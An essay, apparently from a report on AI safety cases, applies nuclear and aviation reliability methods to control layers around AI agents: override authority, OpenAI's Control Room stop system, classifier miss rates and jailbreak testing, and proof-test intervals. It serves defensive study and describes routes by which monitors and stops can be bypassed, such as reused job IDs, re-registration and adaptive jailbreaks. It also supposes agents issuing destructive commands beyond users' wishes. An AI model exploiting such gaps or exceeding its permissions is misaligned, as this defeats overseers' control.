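Making a layer impossible to overrule can cause harm. On 7 October 2008, Qantas Flight 72, an Airbus A330 with 315 people on board, was cruising at 37,000 feet off the coast of Western Australia. Its flight control computers lowered the nose if the wings met the air at too steep an angle, which could cause a stall. According to the Australian Transport Safety Bureau's final report (2011), one of the three units supplying air data began to send false spikes.

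To filter out bad readings, the computers ignored any sudden jump in the angle and used the last good value for 1.2 seconds. But if another spike was present as that period ended, the computers could accept it. On Flight 72 they did, and they pushed the nose down to prevent a stall that was not happening. The captain pulled back on his sidestick, but the aircraft did not respond at first. It dropped 650 feet, and less than three minutes later it pitched down again, less violently. The accident injured at least 110 passengers and nine crew members, 12 of them seriously.

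The investigators knew of no other case in which this design flaw had pitched an aircraft down, in more than 28 million flight hours on the A330 and the similar A340. That is a very low rate, and the accident is a weak argument for removing stall protection. But it shows that a safety case for a layer with this much authority needs a separate claim about spurious actions, with evidence of how the layer responds to bad inputs as well as real emergencies.

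Airbus gave crews a procedure for switching off a faulty data unit and later redesigned the software. The procedure resembles ONR's rule on vetoes because it removes one source of data and leaves the others in service. Boeing gave more authority to 777 pilots, who can overcome similar protection by pushing or pulling harder on the controls. This protects against computer errors but relies more on the pilot.

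ONR's guide reproduces a requirement from the Western European Nuclear Regulators' Association (WENRA) that reactor protection systems be designed to minimise the likelihood of operators defeating them in normal operation and during expected disturbances. The systems must also not prevent operators from taking correct actions that are necessary in a design basis accident.

The two demands apply largely to different circumstances, so the safety case can support them with separate evidence. For normal operation, the owner can show that staff accounts cannot disable the layer. For emergencies, the owner has to work out which actions people might need to take, then run exercises to see whether the layer obstructs them.

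How much power people need to overrule the layer depends partly on whether its action leads to a safe state. An aircraft in flight has no equivalent of shutdown, but a reactor that shuts down unnecessarily is normally safer than one that fails to shut down when it should, so ONR can forbid overrides of reactor shutdown. Even so, ONR warns that frequent false trips mean more restarts, put pressure on staff to return to operation, and erode their belief that the next trip is genuine.

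The database gate can usually refuse a command safely, but refusing the second half of a repair may be unsafe. The owner could create an override that releases one specified command, requires approval from two people outside the migration team, and expires after 15 minutes. The reviewer would then have to count errors made through the override as failures of the layer. Suppose the gate correctly refuses all 20 destructive commands a year but also refuses 180 legitimate ones. If staff mistake one of the 20 for a false alarm and release it, one destructive command a year reaches the database, which is 50 times the owner's limit. Reducing false alarms may therefore improve safety more than a stricter approval form would.

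### Users, deploying companies and the developer's staff

An AI agent may have several control layers, with different people able to disable each one. The claim that "operators cannot switch it off" is too vague unless the safety case specifies which people and which layer.

Users can often overrule a layer that monitors their own sessions. For example, if OpenAI's session monitor pauses the company's long-running model, the user can resume the work if they decide the monitor was wrong. Letting users do this is sensible when they understand the task and would bear most of the harm. But it gives little protection against a user who wants the harmful result, and a hurried user may press "continue" without checking.

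The company deploying a model usually controls the permissions around it, so someone at the company can change, for instance, the approval limit on Koch's purchasing agent. Some settings let a company restrict its own staff. Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, has a mode that skips permission requests, and administrators can disable that mode across the company. A reviewer would still have to check whether an employee could run a different copy of the tool under a personal account.

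Developers can also run checks on their own servers, where users and deploying companies cannot access them. The developer's staff are then the most important group to consider, because they can exempt a workload, change a threshold or dismiss an alert as false. OpenAI's researchers, for example, reduced the safeguards for the July 2026 evaluation as part of their job.

Senior managers can also overrule a safeguard, which is less visible than a technical bypass. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, an internal Safety Advisory Group recommends what safeguards a model needs, and the company's leadership can approve or reject its recommendations. A committee of the board oversees these decisions. Records of past recommendations and decisions would be better evidence of whether a safeguard would stay in place during a disagreement over a launch date, which technical access controls cannot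 show.

For each layer, the reviewer should ask for a list of the roles that can stop it, weaken it, exempt work from it or restart work it has stopped. The owner can then test the list by trying each action with ordinary accounts from every role. The layer's records should also show how often people have used these powers and whether they were right to do so.

### OpenAI's central stop control

OpenAI's monitors caught the September 2026 breach quickly, but the training run did not stop automatically as expected. Staff were confused about whether it should have stopped. NDTV's *OpenAI Builds A 'Kill Switch' To Stop Risky AI Model Work* reports that they shut it down manually about two and a half hours later.

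In November, OpenAI announced a central system for stopping research workloads, described in OpenAI's *Control Room*. ETV Bharat's *OpenAI Develops AI Kill Switch For Rogue Models* (2026) sets out how it works:

1. A researcher's job registers with Control Room and receives an ID linked to an approved safety case.
2. The job sends this ID with every request to the inference engine, the software that runs the model and produces its output.
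3. The engine asks Control Room whether the job may continue, and produces output only if it may.
4. If a person or a monitor orders a stop, Control Room marks the ID as stopped and the engine refuses further requests.

OpenAI says output stops within 35 seconds of the order. The system caches permissions to handle the volume of requests, which causes a delay that the company is trying to eliminate.

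The stop runs in the inference software and does not depend on the researchers' own code. Raj (2026) explains in *Stopped in 35 secs* that OpenAI considered the researchers' code unsuitable for a critical protection because many teams write it and often change it. The inference software has fewer and more uniform paths. This brings the design closer to Anderson's requirements because one mechanism checks every request and analysts have less code to examine.

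For the system to check every time, every engine must use it. The Insider's Russian-language article *OpenAI внедрила систему Control Room, которая за 35 секунд останавливает ИИ-модель* reports that OpenAI continually looks for models running outside Control Room, and that the engines refuse all requests if the service fails or an attacker disables it. This refusal rule already applied to frontier research in November, and OpenAI planned to extend it to other research within days. The rule removes an easy bypass, because crashing Control Room stops the models too. However, frequent false stops or outages would give researchers the same incentive as the German machine workers to find a way round Control Room.

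Researchers own the code that attaches the job ID to each request, so a reviewer should test whether a stopped job can continue by sending another job's ID. The reviewer should also test whether a researcher can restart the stopped work by registering it under a new ID with the old safety case. Each attempt should fail unless someone with the right authority has approved it.

Stopping the model's output also does not undo what the model has already started, and may not halt it. The researchers' code keeps running after the stop. If an agent has launched a script that deletes files, the script may keep running without further output from the model, so the safety case has to include another way to end it.

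The 35 seconds begin only when Control Room receives an order, so they do not include the time needed to detect a problem or resolve confusion about whether to act. In September, the system would have replaced only the slow manual shutdown. CIOL's *OpenAI Builds 35-Second Kill Switch for Risky AI Research* reports that OpenAI has published no independent test results or figures on how often the system has stopped jobs or acted on false alerts. A safety case could reasonably use the 35 seconds as a design target. To claim it as measured performance, OpenAI would need to show timed stops of real jobs under heavy load, including trials in which other services had failed.

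The figure applies only to research workloads. OpenAI serves customers through separate infrastructure, and Raj reports that this infrastructure has its own systems for taking a model down. A company that deploys an OpenAI model would therefore need evidence about those systems instead.

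## Testing the layer and putting a number on its reliability

Once the database owner has closed the ways around the gate, the reviewer still needs to know how often the gate fails on the commands that reach it. The owner needs a probability of failure on demand (pfd) of 0.001. The usual way to support such a figure is to test the layer on thousands of demands and look for failures. A good layer will probably show none, so the difficulty is working out what a test with no failures proves.

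### What a clean run of tests proves

If the gate's true pfd is q and the tests are independent, the gate passes N of them in a row with probability (1 − q)^N. A gate with a pfd of 0.001 would pass 1,000 tests 37% of the time, so passing them is weak evidence that a gate is any better than that. It would pass 4,600 tests only 1% of the time. Engineers whose gate passes 4,600 tests without a failure can therefore claim with 99% confidence that its pfd is 0.001 or lower.

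*A conservative confidence bound for the probability of failure on demand* (Bishop and Povyakalo, 2020) gives the general rule that after N tests without a failure, the upper bound on the pfd is ln(1/α)/N, where α is one minus the confidence level. Supporting a pfd ten times lower therefore takes ten times as many tests, and a pfd of 0.0001 takes about 46,000 at 99% confidence. The database gate meets 20 real demands a year, so it would need 230 years of service without a failure to support even a pfd of 0.001. At 95% confidence it would still need 150 years, so the owner has to simulate the demands.

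The confidence level describes the test, but is easily mistaken for the probability that the gate is good. Suppose that ten of every thousand gates on the market are nearly faultless and the other 990 have a pfd of 0.001. The ten good gates would pass 4,600 tests, but so would about ten of the others. About half the gates that passed would therefore have a pfd of 0.001.

The rule also depends on conditions that Bishop and Povyakalo take from IEC 61508. The tests must follow the same distribution as real demands, each test must be independent of the others, and the test equipment must detect every failure. A reactor protection system meets the independence condition easily, because staff reset it after each trip and its software restarts from the same state. A gate that keeps a running total of deletions carries state from one command to the next, so its testers should treat a whole session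 as one demand and reset the gate between sessions. To detect every failure, they should check that the data survived, because the gate might send a refusal message after the database has already run the command.

The software must also pass every test. If it fails one, engineers correct it and start counting again from zero. A reviewer should ask how often they have done this, because if ten successive versions each have a pfd of 0.001, there is about a 10% chance that at least one will pass all 4,600 tests by luck.

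### Making the simulated demands realistic

A bridge that carries ten tonnes will normally carry nine, so engineers can infer the result of one test from another. *The Use of Computers in Safety-Critical Applications* (Advisory Committee on the Safety of Nuclear Installations, 1997) explains that software tests don't support this inference because software logic is discontinuous. A gate may refuse one command and allow another that differs by a single character.

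Each simulated demand must be possible, and *Reliability estimation from appropriate testing of plant protection software* (May, Hughes and Lunn, 1995) also requires the simulated inputs to follow the distribution that the software will meet in operation. For the database gate, the fault schedule gives a first estimate of that distribution: 45% of demands come from misread requests, 30% from mistaking the live database for a test copy, 15% from planted instructions and 10% from failed updates. A set of 4,600 tests should therefore contain about 690 planted instructions.

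Suppose the gate misses one planted instruction in 200 and nothing else. Its pfd is 0.00075, which meets the target. If planted instructions later become half of all demands, the pfd rises to 0.0025 even though the gate has not changed. The overall result would not have shown this weakness. For planted instructions alone, 690 tests without a failure would support a pfd claim of only 0.0067.

Estimating failures separately for each operating condition helps expose such weaknesses. In *CUBICS*, Herd, Kelly and Trapp (2026) divide a learned component's operating conditions into situations, such as rain at night, and keep a failure estimate for each. They then weight the estimates by how often each situation occurs. The data can come from "shadow mode", in which the component processes real inputs without controlling anything. When they tried this on a program that detects people and vehicles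 in road images, they found local weaknesses and shortages of data that a single average had hidden. The database owner could run a new gate in shadow mode beside the old one and compare their decisions, although real destructive commands would still be rare.

### Sizewell B

The Sizewell B nuclear power station in England was an early test of these methods on a large program. Its primary protection system ran on computers and covered every fault in the design, while a secondary system without computers covered the more likely ones, according to Hansard (1989), the record of parliamentary proceedings. Hansard's *Sizewell B* records that the nuclear inspectorate would not let the primary software operate until Nuclear Electric, the station's operator, had made an acceptable safety case.

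The primary system had about 100,000 lines of code. Littlewood and Rushby (2012), in *Reasoning About The Reliability Of Diverse Two-Channel Systems*, explain that nobody thought it plausible to claim that so much software was free of faults. The requirement was a probability of failure on demand no worse than 0.001. Engineers tested a representative set of the equipment with a test harness from Rolls-Royce and Associates, which Tooley and Stokes (1992) describe in *Dynamic testing of the primary protection system*. They ran 5,000 simulated demands on the final version, which Bishop and Povyakalo report as support for the 0.001 figure at 99% confidence. If there are no failures, 5,000 demands give an upper bound of 0.00092 at that confidence level, so the tests supported the claim by a narrow margin.

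Analysts also examined the code without running it. Ward (1993) describes this work in *The Rigorous Retrospective Static Analysis of the Sizewell 'B' Primary Protection System*. Static analysis can find a fault triggered by an input that random tests would almost never include, but it does not give a failure rate.

ONR now expects a safety case for such software to show "production excellence", meaning that the supplier followed good practice and the relevant standards, and to add independent measures that build confidence in the finished product. EDF Energy (2024) lists commissioning tests, prior use, static analysis and tests of the complete product among the measures a licensee can choose from. For the EPR reactor, ONR noted that these activities should use the final version of the software, because tests of an earlier version would miss the last changes.

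Faster computers have made stronger reliability claims possible. Littlewood and Povyakalo (2012), in *Conservative bounds for the pfd of a 1-out-of-2 software-based system*, report that the plan for the UK EPR envisaged perhaps 50,000 test cases. If all passed, they would support a pfd of 0.00009 at 99% confidence, just enough to meet the revised claim of 0.0001 for that reactor's protection system. The University of Bristol's *New statistical testing methods enhance confidence in software for safe nuclear energy* reports a way to estimate reliability by running the software on simulated hardware, which could let engineers run very many tests at once.

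At Sizewell B and later at Hinkley Point C, engineers had hardware for only one component of the system at a time. Bishop and Povyakalo therefore worked out what separate tests of the parts prove about the whole, without assuming that the parts fail independently. If harm requires two layers to fail on the same demand, the tests of each layer can be added together, because a demand that defeats both would show up in a test of either. So 2,300 clean tests of each layer count as 4,600 tests of the pair. If either of two parts can cause a failure alone, as the gate's detector and its blocking mechanism can, the engineers need 4,600 clean tests of each.

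### Why two pfds cannot simply be multiplied

Sizewell B's claim of one failure in ten million demands for the most frequent faults was far beyond what tests of the software could show. With 0.001 from the primary system, the secondary had to contribute another 0.0001, and the two systems had to fail independently. Knight and Leveson's experiment had shown that separately written programs may not do so. Littlewood and Miller (1989) put the problem in a formula, which also covers programs that teams have deliberately built by different methods:

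P(both fail) = pfdA × pfdB + Cov(θA, θB)

Here θA is the difficulty of a demand for layer A, meaning the chance that a program developed in A's way would fail on it, and θB is the corresponding difficulty for layer B. The covariance, Cov, measures how much the two difficulties vary together across demands. It is positive if demands that are hard for A also tend to be hard for B.

In the example of hard and easy inputs that illustrated Eckhardt and Lee's model, two programs with a pfd of 0.001 each failed together once in 10,000 demands. The product of their pfds is only one in a million, so the covariance accounts for almost all the joint failures. If the hard demands for one program were entirely different from those for the other, the covariance would be minus one in a million, and the programs would never fail together. Littlewood and Miller showed that using different methods could achieve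 this in principle. But engineers can rarely estimate the covariance for a particular pair of programs, so they usually cannot calculate how often the pair will fail together.

Some engineers multiply the channels' failure probabilities anyway. Littlewood and Povyakalo describe discussions about a two-channel protection system that needed a probability of failure on demand of one in a million. The engineers proposed 0.0001 for one channel and 0.01 for the other, and argued that both figures were cautious enough to make up for any modest dependence between the channels' failures. Littlewood and Povyakalo objected that the engineers had not shown that this caution outweighed the optimism of treating the failures as independent.

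They suggest that the assessor state a probability that the channels fail together no more often than independent channels would. If each channel has a pfd of 0.001 and the assessor is 90% sure that this condition holds, the worst-case average pfd for the pair is about 0.0001, a hundred times the product of the two pfds. After 2,000 failure-free tests of the pair, that average falls to about 0.00002. For channels with pfds of 0.0001 and 0.001, an assessor with 10% doubt would need 43,667 failure-free tests to claim a pfd of one in a million, but an assessor with 1% doubt would need only 1,055. The claim then depends mostly on the assessor's belief about independence, so a reviewer should ask for evidence supporting that belief.

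### A layer that may be perfect

Littlewood and Rushby avoid the covariance when one of the two components is very simple. The secondary system at Sizewell B was simple enough that someone might reasonably claim its design had no faults. They call such a layer "possibly perfect", where perfect means it would never fail in the critical way, however long it ran. Nobody can be certain that a layer is perfect, so the assessor gives a probability that it is imperfect.

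Let pA be the chance that the agent issues a destructive command on a randomly chosen job, and let pB be the probability that the gate is imperfect. The argument has four steps:

1. Harm requires the agent to issue a destructive command and the gate to miss it.
2. A perfect gate misses nothing, so harm requires an imperfect gate.
3. The argument then assumes the worst, that an imperfect gate misses every destructive command. The chance of harm is therefore at most the chance that the agent errs and the gate is imperfect.
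4. Imperfection is a fixed fact about the gate and is the same for every job. If pA and pB are known, learning that the gate is imperfect gives no information about whether the agent will err on the next job. The chance of both is therefore pA × pB.

The last step would not work with the gate's pfd in place of pB. When the agent fails on a job, the job is more likely to be hard, so the gate is more likely to fail on it too. The agent's failure doesn't make it more likely that the gate contains a fault.

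The agent attempts 16 deletions a year. If a reviewer accepts a probability of imperfection of 0.01 for the gate that blocks them, the expected number that get through is at most 0.16 a year, which is eight times the owner's limit. At a probability of 0.001, the bound is 0.016, just within the limit. The owner could also put an AI monitor in front of the gate. If the monitor misses 30% of the agent's deletions, 4.8 a year reach the gate, and the bound falls to 0.048 at the first probability or 0.0048 at the second. The reviewer can treat the agent and its monitor as a single complex component because the argument depends only on the rate at which they fail together. The bound does not cover the agent's four overwrites a year.

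These are averages over what the gate might be like. At a probability of imperfection of 0.01, the gate most likely never fails, but it has a 1% chance of containing a fault, and under the worst-case assumption a faulty gate would let every deletion through. ONR's worry about the "rogue" therefore applies to this method too.

### Beliefs that depend on each other

Assessors do not know pA and pB exactly, and their beliefs about the two may be linked. If they see the agent destroy data in an unexpected way, they may wonder whether the gate's designers understood the requirement either. Littlewood and Rushby deal with this by setting aside a probability, C, for faults common to both, such as a misunderstood requirement or a shared sensor. They assume that both components fail whenever such a fault exists. The pfd of the whole arrangement is then at most:

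C + (1 − C) × P\*A × P\*B

P\*A and P\*B are the assessor's average estimates, assuming no common fault, of the first component's pfd and the probability that the second is imperfect. Littlewood and Rushby suggest 0.00001, 0.001 and 0.01 as plausible values of C, P\*A and P\*B, which give a pfd of about 0.00002. For the AI monitor and the gate, values of 0.0001, 0.3 and 0.001 give a pfd of 0.0004 per attempted deletion, or 0.0064 deletions a year.

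C also limits how much the arrangement can achieve. If the other two terms are each 0.0001, their product is one in 100 million, but a C of 0.00001 makes the overall figure a thousand times worse. Littlewood and Rushby describe a later method that doesn't need C, in which assessors "multiply the claims and add the doubts". An assessor who is 95% confident that the first pfd is below 0.0001, and 90% confident that the probability of imperfection is below 0.0001, can be 85% confident that the joint pfd is below one in 100 million. The rest of the safety case has to deal with the remaining 15% doubt.

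It is also hard to increase confidence in perfection by testing. A program with a tiny pfd would pass the same tests as a perfect one. Zhao, Littlewood and colleagues (2017), in *Modelling the probability of failure on demand (pfd) of a 1-out-of-2 system*, recall their earlier finding that, under the most pessimistic assumptions, even an infinite number of clean tests would not raise an assessor's confidence. They therefore replace perfection with "quasi-perfection", a pfd below some small value ε. If pB is now the probability that the layer is not quasi-perfect, the bound becomes:

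ε × (1 − pB) + pA × pB

For ε, they suggest a value so low that the layer will probably never fail in its lifetime. A gate that faces 16 deletions a year for 12 years has a 99% chance of handling them all without failure if its pfd is about 0.00005. With that ε, a monitor that misses 30% and a pB of 0.001, the bound is 0.00035 per attempt, or 0.0056 deletions a year. This is slightly worse than the 0.0048 for possible perfection, but tests can now support the claim. About 92,000 clean tests would show a pfd of 0.00005 at 99% confidence, and a small program can process that many simulated commands quickly.

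### The cost of spurious action

Adding a layer reduces missed demands but creates another source of spurious action, since either layer can block a command on its own. Littlewood and Rushby compare these effects by adding up their costs. They multiply the cost of an accident by the demand rate and the joint pfd, then add, for each layer, the cost of a spurious action multiplied by its rate. For a possibly perfect layer, that rate is the probability that the layer is imperfect in this respect, multiplied by how often it would act spuriously if imperfect.

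A low demand rate reduces only the risk that the layer fails to act when needed, because the layer can act spuriously at any time. Where a spurious action is dangerous, Littlewood and Rushby suggest that the probability that the layer is imperfect may have to be as low as one in a million. Failure-free tests on ordinary inputs could relax this to about one in a thousand, because they are evidence that even an imperfect layer would rarely act spuriously.

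A layer that meets its specification can still do harm if it monitors the wrong thing. In May 1997, the pilots of American Airlines Flight 903, an Airbus A300, were trying to recover from a series of stalls. A monitor on the aircraft was designed to treat any roll faster than 40 degrees a second as implausible, and therefore as a sign that one of the aircraft's data connections had failed. The aircraft really was rolling that fast, and the monitor triggered an automatic reset that blanked the pilots' instrument displays for a while. The monitor worked as designed, so proving that it met its specification would not have helped. Littlewood and Rushby conclude that assessors have to estimate separately how reliably the monitored property indicates the real hazard.

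### Fixed rules and learned classifiers

A small gate with a fixed rule suits this method. Engineers can state the rule exactly, then either prove that a few hundred lines of code implement it or generate the code from the rule with a tool. A reviewer might then accept that the gate has a low probability of departing from its specification, and examine whether the specification covers the hazard.

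A learned classifier has no short specification to prove it against, and its tests normally reveal misses. Littlewood and Rushby say that a single failure in final testing invalidates a claim of perfection. The classifier's probability of imperfection is therefore 1, and the bound pA × pB becomes pA, the failure rate of the agent alone. The classifier may still stop most harmful actions, but the bound does not reflect this, so the owner has to measure how often it misses them when it guards this particular agent.

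Anthropic published such figures for a classifier that approves or blocks its coding agent's actions in place of the user. *Claude Code auto mode* (2026) reports that the classifier missed 17% of 52 real actions in which the agent had exceeded what the user wanted, and 5.7% of 1,000 artificial attempts to leak data. The two sets involve different kinds of harm, so the comparison is rough, but a safety case about the agent's own mistakes should use the real cases. With so few of them, the nine misses would be consistent with a pfd as high as 0.28 at 95% confidence. The classifier also blocked 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary actions.

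### Demands that an adversary chooses

All the statistics so far assume that demands arrive at random, but an attacker looks for a demand that the layer misses and then repeats it. If a gate misses one command in 100,000, random tests will probably show a low pfd, even though the pfd is 1 for an attacker who has found that command.

Published tests of AI safeguards show that the results depend heavily on who chooses the inputs. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) tested 12 defences against jailbreaks (inputs that make a model do what its safeguards should prevent) and related attacks. Most of the defences had originally been reported to have attack success rates near zero, but attacks adapted to each defence succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of them. A reviewer should therefore give little weight to a safeguard's success rate against a fixed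 list of old attacks.

Anthropic's classifiers against chemical, biological and similar misuse have had more demanding tests. In *Constitutional Classifiers*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) ran 10,000 artificial jailbreak attempts, of which 86% succeeded without the classifiers and 4.4% with them. The classifiers raised the refusal rate on ordinary traffic by 0.38 percentage points and the computation required by 23.7%. Separately, people spent an estimated 3,000 hours attacking an earlier prototype, and none found a universal jailbreak, meaning one that works across most of the forbidden questions. That prototype refused too many harmless requests for practical use, so its results may not hold for the version meant for customers. When Anthropic opened a newer version to the public in February 2025, four participants got through all eight levels within a week, one of them with a universal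 jailbreak.

*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes the next generation of classifiers, which refused 0.05% of ordinary traffic. Anthropic counted one serious vulnerability in about 198,000 attempts over 1,700 hours. This result does not establish a probability of failure on demand of one in 198,000. The attempts were not independent, because attackers learn from each failure, and anyone who knew of the vulnerability could have used it repeatedly until Anthropic fixed it.

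The effort needed to defeat a layer is a more useful measure than a pfd. The UK's AI Security Institute reported in its *Frontier AI Trends Report* (2025) that its experts had found universal jailbreaks for every system they tested. But the time they needed to defeat the safeguards against biological misuse rose from about ten minutes to more than seven hours between two models released six months apart. A pfd would not have shown this improvement, since both sets of safeguards eventually failed.

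*An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) bases its argument on how much effort it takes to evade the safeguards. A hypothetical developer hires people to attack the safeguards and estimates this effort from the results. The developer then estimates the remaining risk by putting this figure into a model of how many would-be attackers the extra work would deter. After release, the developer keeps updating the risk estimate and responds if it approaches the limit.

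The database owner could apply the same reasoning to planted instructions. Suppose 50 people a year try to make the agent delete a table. If a way past the gate takes ten minutes to find, nearly all of them may succeed. If it takes a week, perhaps two will persist. The safety case would depend heavily on that estimate of two, and testing the gate can't show how many people would persist. The safety case would also fail if one of the two published the method, because everyone else could then use it with almost no effort. This is why the example safety case includes continued monitoring and a rapid response. Its developer is hypothetical, so the example shows how to organise the evidence but offers none about a real product.

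### Safety gained, hazard left and availability lost

A count of missed demands also treats every miss as equally serious. Guerin, Ferreira and colleagues (2022), in *Unifying Evaluation of Machine Learning Safety Monitors*, propose three scores that take account of the consequences:

- *Safety gain* is how much safer the system is with the monitor than without it.
- *Residual hazard* is how much less safe the monitored system is than one that never makes a mistake.
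- *Availability cost* is how much useful work the monitor prevents.

Safety gain and residual hazard add up to the whole hazard of the unmonitored system, so a monitor that improves one also improves the other. Suppose an AI monitor stops 14 of the agent's 20 destructive commands. If each of those 14 would have taken an hour to repair, and each of the six it misses takes 50 hours, the safety gain is 14 hours and the residual hazard is 300 hours. The monitor therefore removes less than 5% of the harm even though it stops 70% of the destructive commands.

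The safety gain can be negative, for example if the monitor often blocks the second half of a repair. The results also depend on how the analyst scores each outcome, so the safety case should state and justify the scoring. Guerin and colleagues warn that the scores apply only to one model in one set of operating conditions.

### Building confidence through cautious roll-out

Tests can leave doubts that only real use will settle, so many developers begin on a small scale and expand if nothing goes wrong. Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini (2022), in *Bootstrapping confidence in future safety based on past safe operation*, calculate how fast developers can justify expanding. They start with the probability, before operation begins, that the system has no dangerous design fault. They then make the most pessimistic assumptions about everything else and work out how much further operation a clean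 record supports.

If the owner of the database gate is 92% sure that it has no such fault, then after any amount of clean operation the owner can be 95% confident of no accident in about five times as much further operation. Suppose the owner first uses the gate on five databases for a year, or 60 database-months. If that year is clean, it supports another 300 database-months, enough for 50 databases for six months. If those six months are also clean, the total of 360 database-months supports another 1,800, or three years on the same 50 databases.

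Faster expansion uses up the allowance sooner. If the number of databases grows at a constant rate, a year without failures supports only about 1.45 further years, compared with five if the number stays constant. Most of the confidence comes from the starting belief. An owner who wanted 95% confidence over a period 100 times as long as the trial would have to start out 95% sure that the gate was faultless, and the trial would add almost nothing. Such beliefs can be badly wrong. Bishop and colleagues point out that the early Space Shuttle software had a one in 67 chance per flight of failing to start properly, despite expensive development and verification.

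Nobody could reasonably be 92% sure that a learned classifier has no dangerous fault. For self-driving cars, Bishop and colleagues start instead from a belief that the accident rate is very low, and rely on that belief only for a short first period in which even that rate would cause very few accidents. A classifier that misses 17% of harmful actions is far from meeting this condition. Its owner can still learn from a small trial but must limit the harm by other means, such as letting the agent work only on databases that staff can restore.

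The calculation also assumes that the chance of an accident on each demand stays constant as the roll-out grows. An attacker who finds a way past the gate while it guards five databases has good reason to wait until it guards 50.

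## Detecting failures the layer does not report

Test results apply to the layer as it was at the time of testing. A gate that refused all 4,600 test commands in March may break in April. If it breaks visibly, staff can stop the agent until they repair the gate. If its status light stays green, the agent keeps running without a working gate and nobody knows. Engineers call this a silent failure, and the harm it can do depends largely on how long it lasts.

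### Four groups of fault

ONR classifies safety system faults as safe or dangerous, and as revealed or unrevealed. A dangerous fault partly or wholly prevents the safety function. A revealed fault is detected when it happens or soon afterwards.

| Group | ONR's example | Similar fault in the database gate |
|---|---|---|
| I: safe, revealed | A wire breaks in a sensor circuit whose lowest genuine reading is still a small current. The current drops below that level, which reveals the break and triggers the safety action | The gate crashes, and the database refuses every command |
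| II: safe, unrevealed | A switch for selecting a veto fails. Protection stays on, and staff discover the fault only when they test the switch or need the veto | The override for releasing a refused command stops working |
| III: dangerous, revealed | A similar sensor circuit breaks and staff can see that it has, but no safety action follows | The gate cannot load its rules, so it lets commands through and sounds an alarm |
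| IV: dangerous, unrevealed | A circuit sends pulses when all is well and stops them to trigger the safety action. A fault makes it generate pulses by itself, so it looks healthy but can no longer trigger anything | The gate loads an empty list of rules and approves everything |

ONR considers the fourth group the greatest threat, mainly because of how long these faults can last. Staff might fix a fault that triggers an alarm within an hour, whereas a silent one could last six months. Silent faults can also accumulate. If one of two gates has failed silently, the owner still believes there is a spare, but a fault in the other gate would remove all the protection.

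A system whose faults all fall into the first two groups is probably safe enough for ONR, although its owner may find that it stops work too often. A single fault in the fourth group may prevent ONR from regarding a design as fail-safe. ONR would first ask whether the designer could make the fault safe. If not, the designer should make it reveal itself as soon as possible after it occurs, or redesign the system to reduce its probability of failure on demand.

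### Fail-safe design and its limit

A fail-safe layer moves to a safe state when it fails. ONR accepts that this is very difficult to achieve for every failure, so it looks for fail-safe behaviour in the most likely failures and in the loss of power or other services.

If the database runs each command unless the gate sends a message to stop it, a power cut at the gate lets every command through. Requiring the gate's approval before each command runs means that a power cut blocks commands instead. The second design doesn't help with the empty list of rules, because a gate with that fault still sends approvals.

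ONR warns that the proportion of failures that are safe is not a sound measure, although some licensees call a system fail-safe if that proportion is at least 90%. A gate that fails once a year, with 95% of its failures safe, has 0.05 dangerous failures a year. A gate that fails once in 50 years, with half its failures safe, has 0.01, a fifth as many, even though it falls short of 90%.

A state can also be safe for one hazard and unsafe for another. ONR's example is a seat belt whose buckle tends to stay closed when it fails. This protects the passenger in a collision but traps them if the car then catches fire. Similarly, if the database gate refuses every command, it protects the tables, but it also stops staff from deleting a table of customers' passwords that somebody has accidentally published, which they may urgently need to do. The safety case should therefore state which hazard the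 layer fails safe for, and the reviewer should check the failed state against the other entries in the fault schedule.

### How often to test

Proof tests reveal silent failures, so the interval between tests limits how long these failures can last. A short calculation converts the interval into a pfd:

1. Suppose the layer fails silently λ times a year on average, and engineers test it every T years. The chance of a failure in any one interval is about λT, provided that this is small.
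2. The failure is equally likely at any point in the interval, so on average it leaves the layer out of action for half of it.
3. The layer is therefore out of action for a fraction λT/2 of the time. If demands arrive at random, the same fraction of them find it out of action, so its average pfd is about λT/2.

If the database gate fails silently 0.02 times a year (once in 50 years), a pfd of 0.001 requires a test interval T of 2 × 0.001 / 0.02, or 0.1 years, so the owner has to test the gate about every five weeks. An annual test would give a pfd of 0.01, which is ten times too high.

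The calculation assumes that every test finds every silent failure. Let each test find only a fraction c of them, and let the rest stay hidden until the owner replaces the gate after L years. The average pfd is then about:

cλT/2 + (1 − c)λL/2

The second term does not contain T, so more frequent tests cannot reduce it. The results below are for a gate with a ten-year life.

| Share of silent failures that each test finds | Test interval | Average pfd |
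|---|---|---|
| 100% | Five weeks | 0.001 |
| 90% | Five weeks | 0.011 |
| 90% | One day | 0.010 |
| 99% | Five weeks | 0.002 |
| 99.5% | 18 days | 0.001 |

At 90%, the gate would let through about two destructive commands in ten years, but the owner's limit is one in 50 years. The owner has to improve the tests or shorten the time the remaining failures can stay hidden. If rebuilding a software gate from a trusted copy cleared all the hidden failures, a rebuild every six months and a 90% test every 20 days would meet the limit.

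ONR expects licensees to show that proof tests are fully effective for every part that delivers the safety function. If a test only passes a command to the gate's decision program and reads the verdict, it does not check the connection to the database. A better test uses the agent's own connection to send a real deletion command for a dummy table in the live database, then checks that the table is still there.

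The formula also relies on several assumptions that a safety case should state:

- Silent failures arise at a constant rate and have no connection with demands.
- Testing and repair take negligible time, and a repair leaves the gate as good as new.
- Nobody skips a test or leaves the gate disabled after one.
- The gate makes no other errors. If it also misses one destructive command in 2,000 when it is working, half the allowance has gone and the tests have to be twice as frequent.

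The constant failure rate is the weakest of these assumptions for software, which doesn't wear out like a relay. A software gate is more likely to fail silently after an update, a settings change or the expiry of a security certificate, so the owner should also test it after each such event.

The calculation also assumes that nobody discovers the gate is broken when it misses a command. If staff noticed the first lost table and repaired the gate immediately, each silent failure would lead to the loss of only one table. Losses would then be 0.02 tables a year, exactly the owner's limit, even without proof tests. But it might be months before anyone opens that table, and by then the agent may have deleted several more.

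### What self-tests miss

Many layers test themselves continuously, which can reveal an otherwise silent failure within seconds. ONR regards self-tests as beneficial if they cannot interfere with the safety function, but warns that people may overestimate what the tests cover.

Suppose the database gate has 0.2 dangerous failures a year and the supplier claims that its self-test catches 90% of them. This leaves the 0.02 silent failures a year used above. If the self-test catches only 60%, there are 0.08 silent failures a year, and a proof test every five weeks gives a pfd of 0.004 instead of 0.001. ONR therefore asks for a conservative claim and a sensitivity study, which repeats the calculation with less favourable figures. The self-test also needs testing, and it is hard to show that this test is complete when the self-test runs on the equipment it checks.

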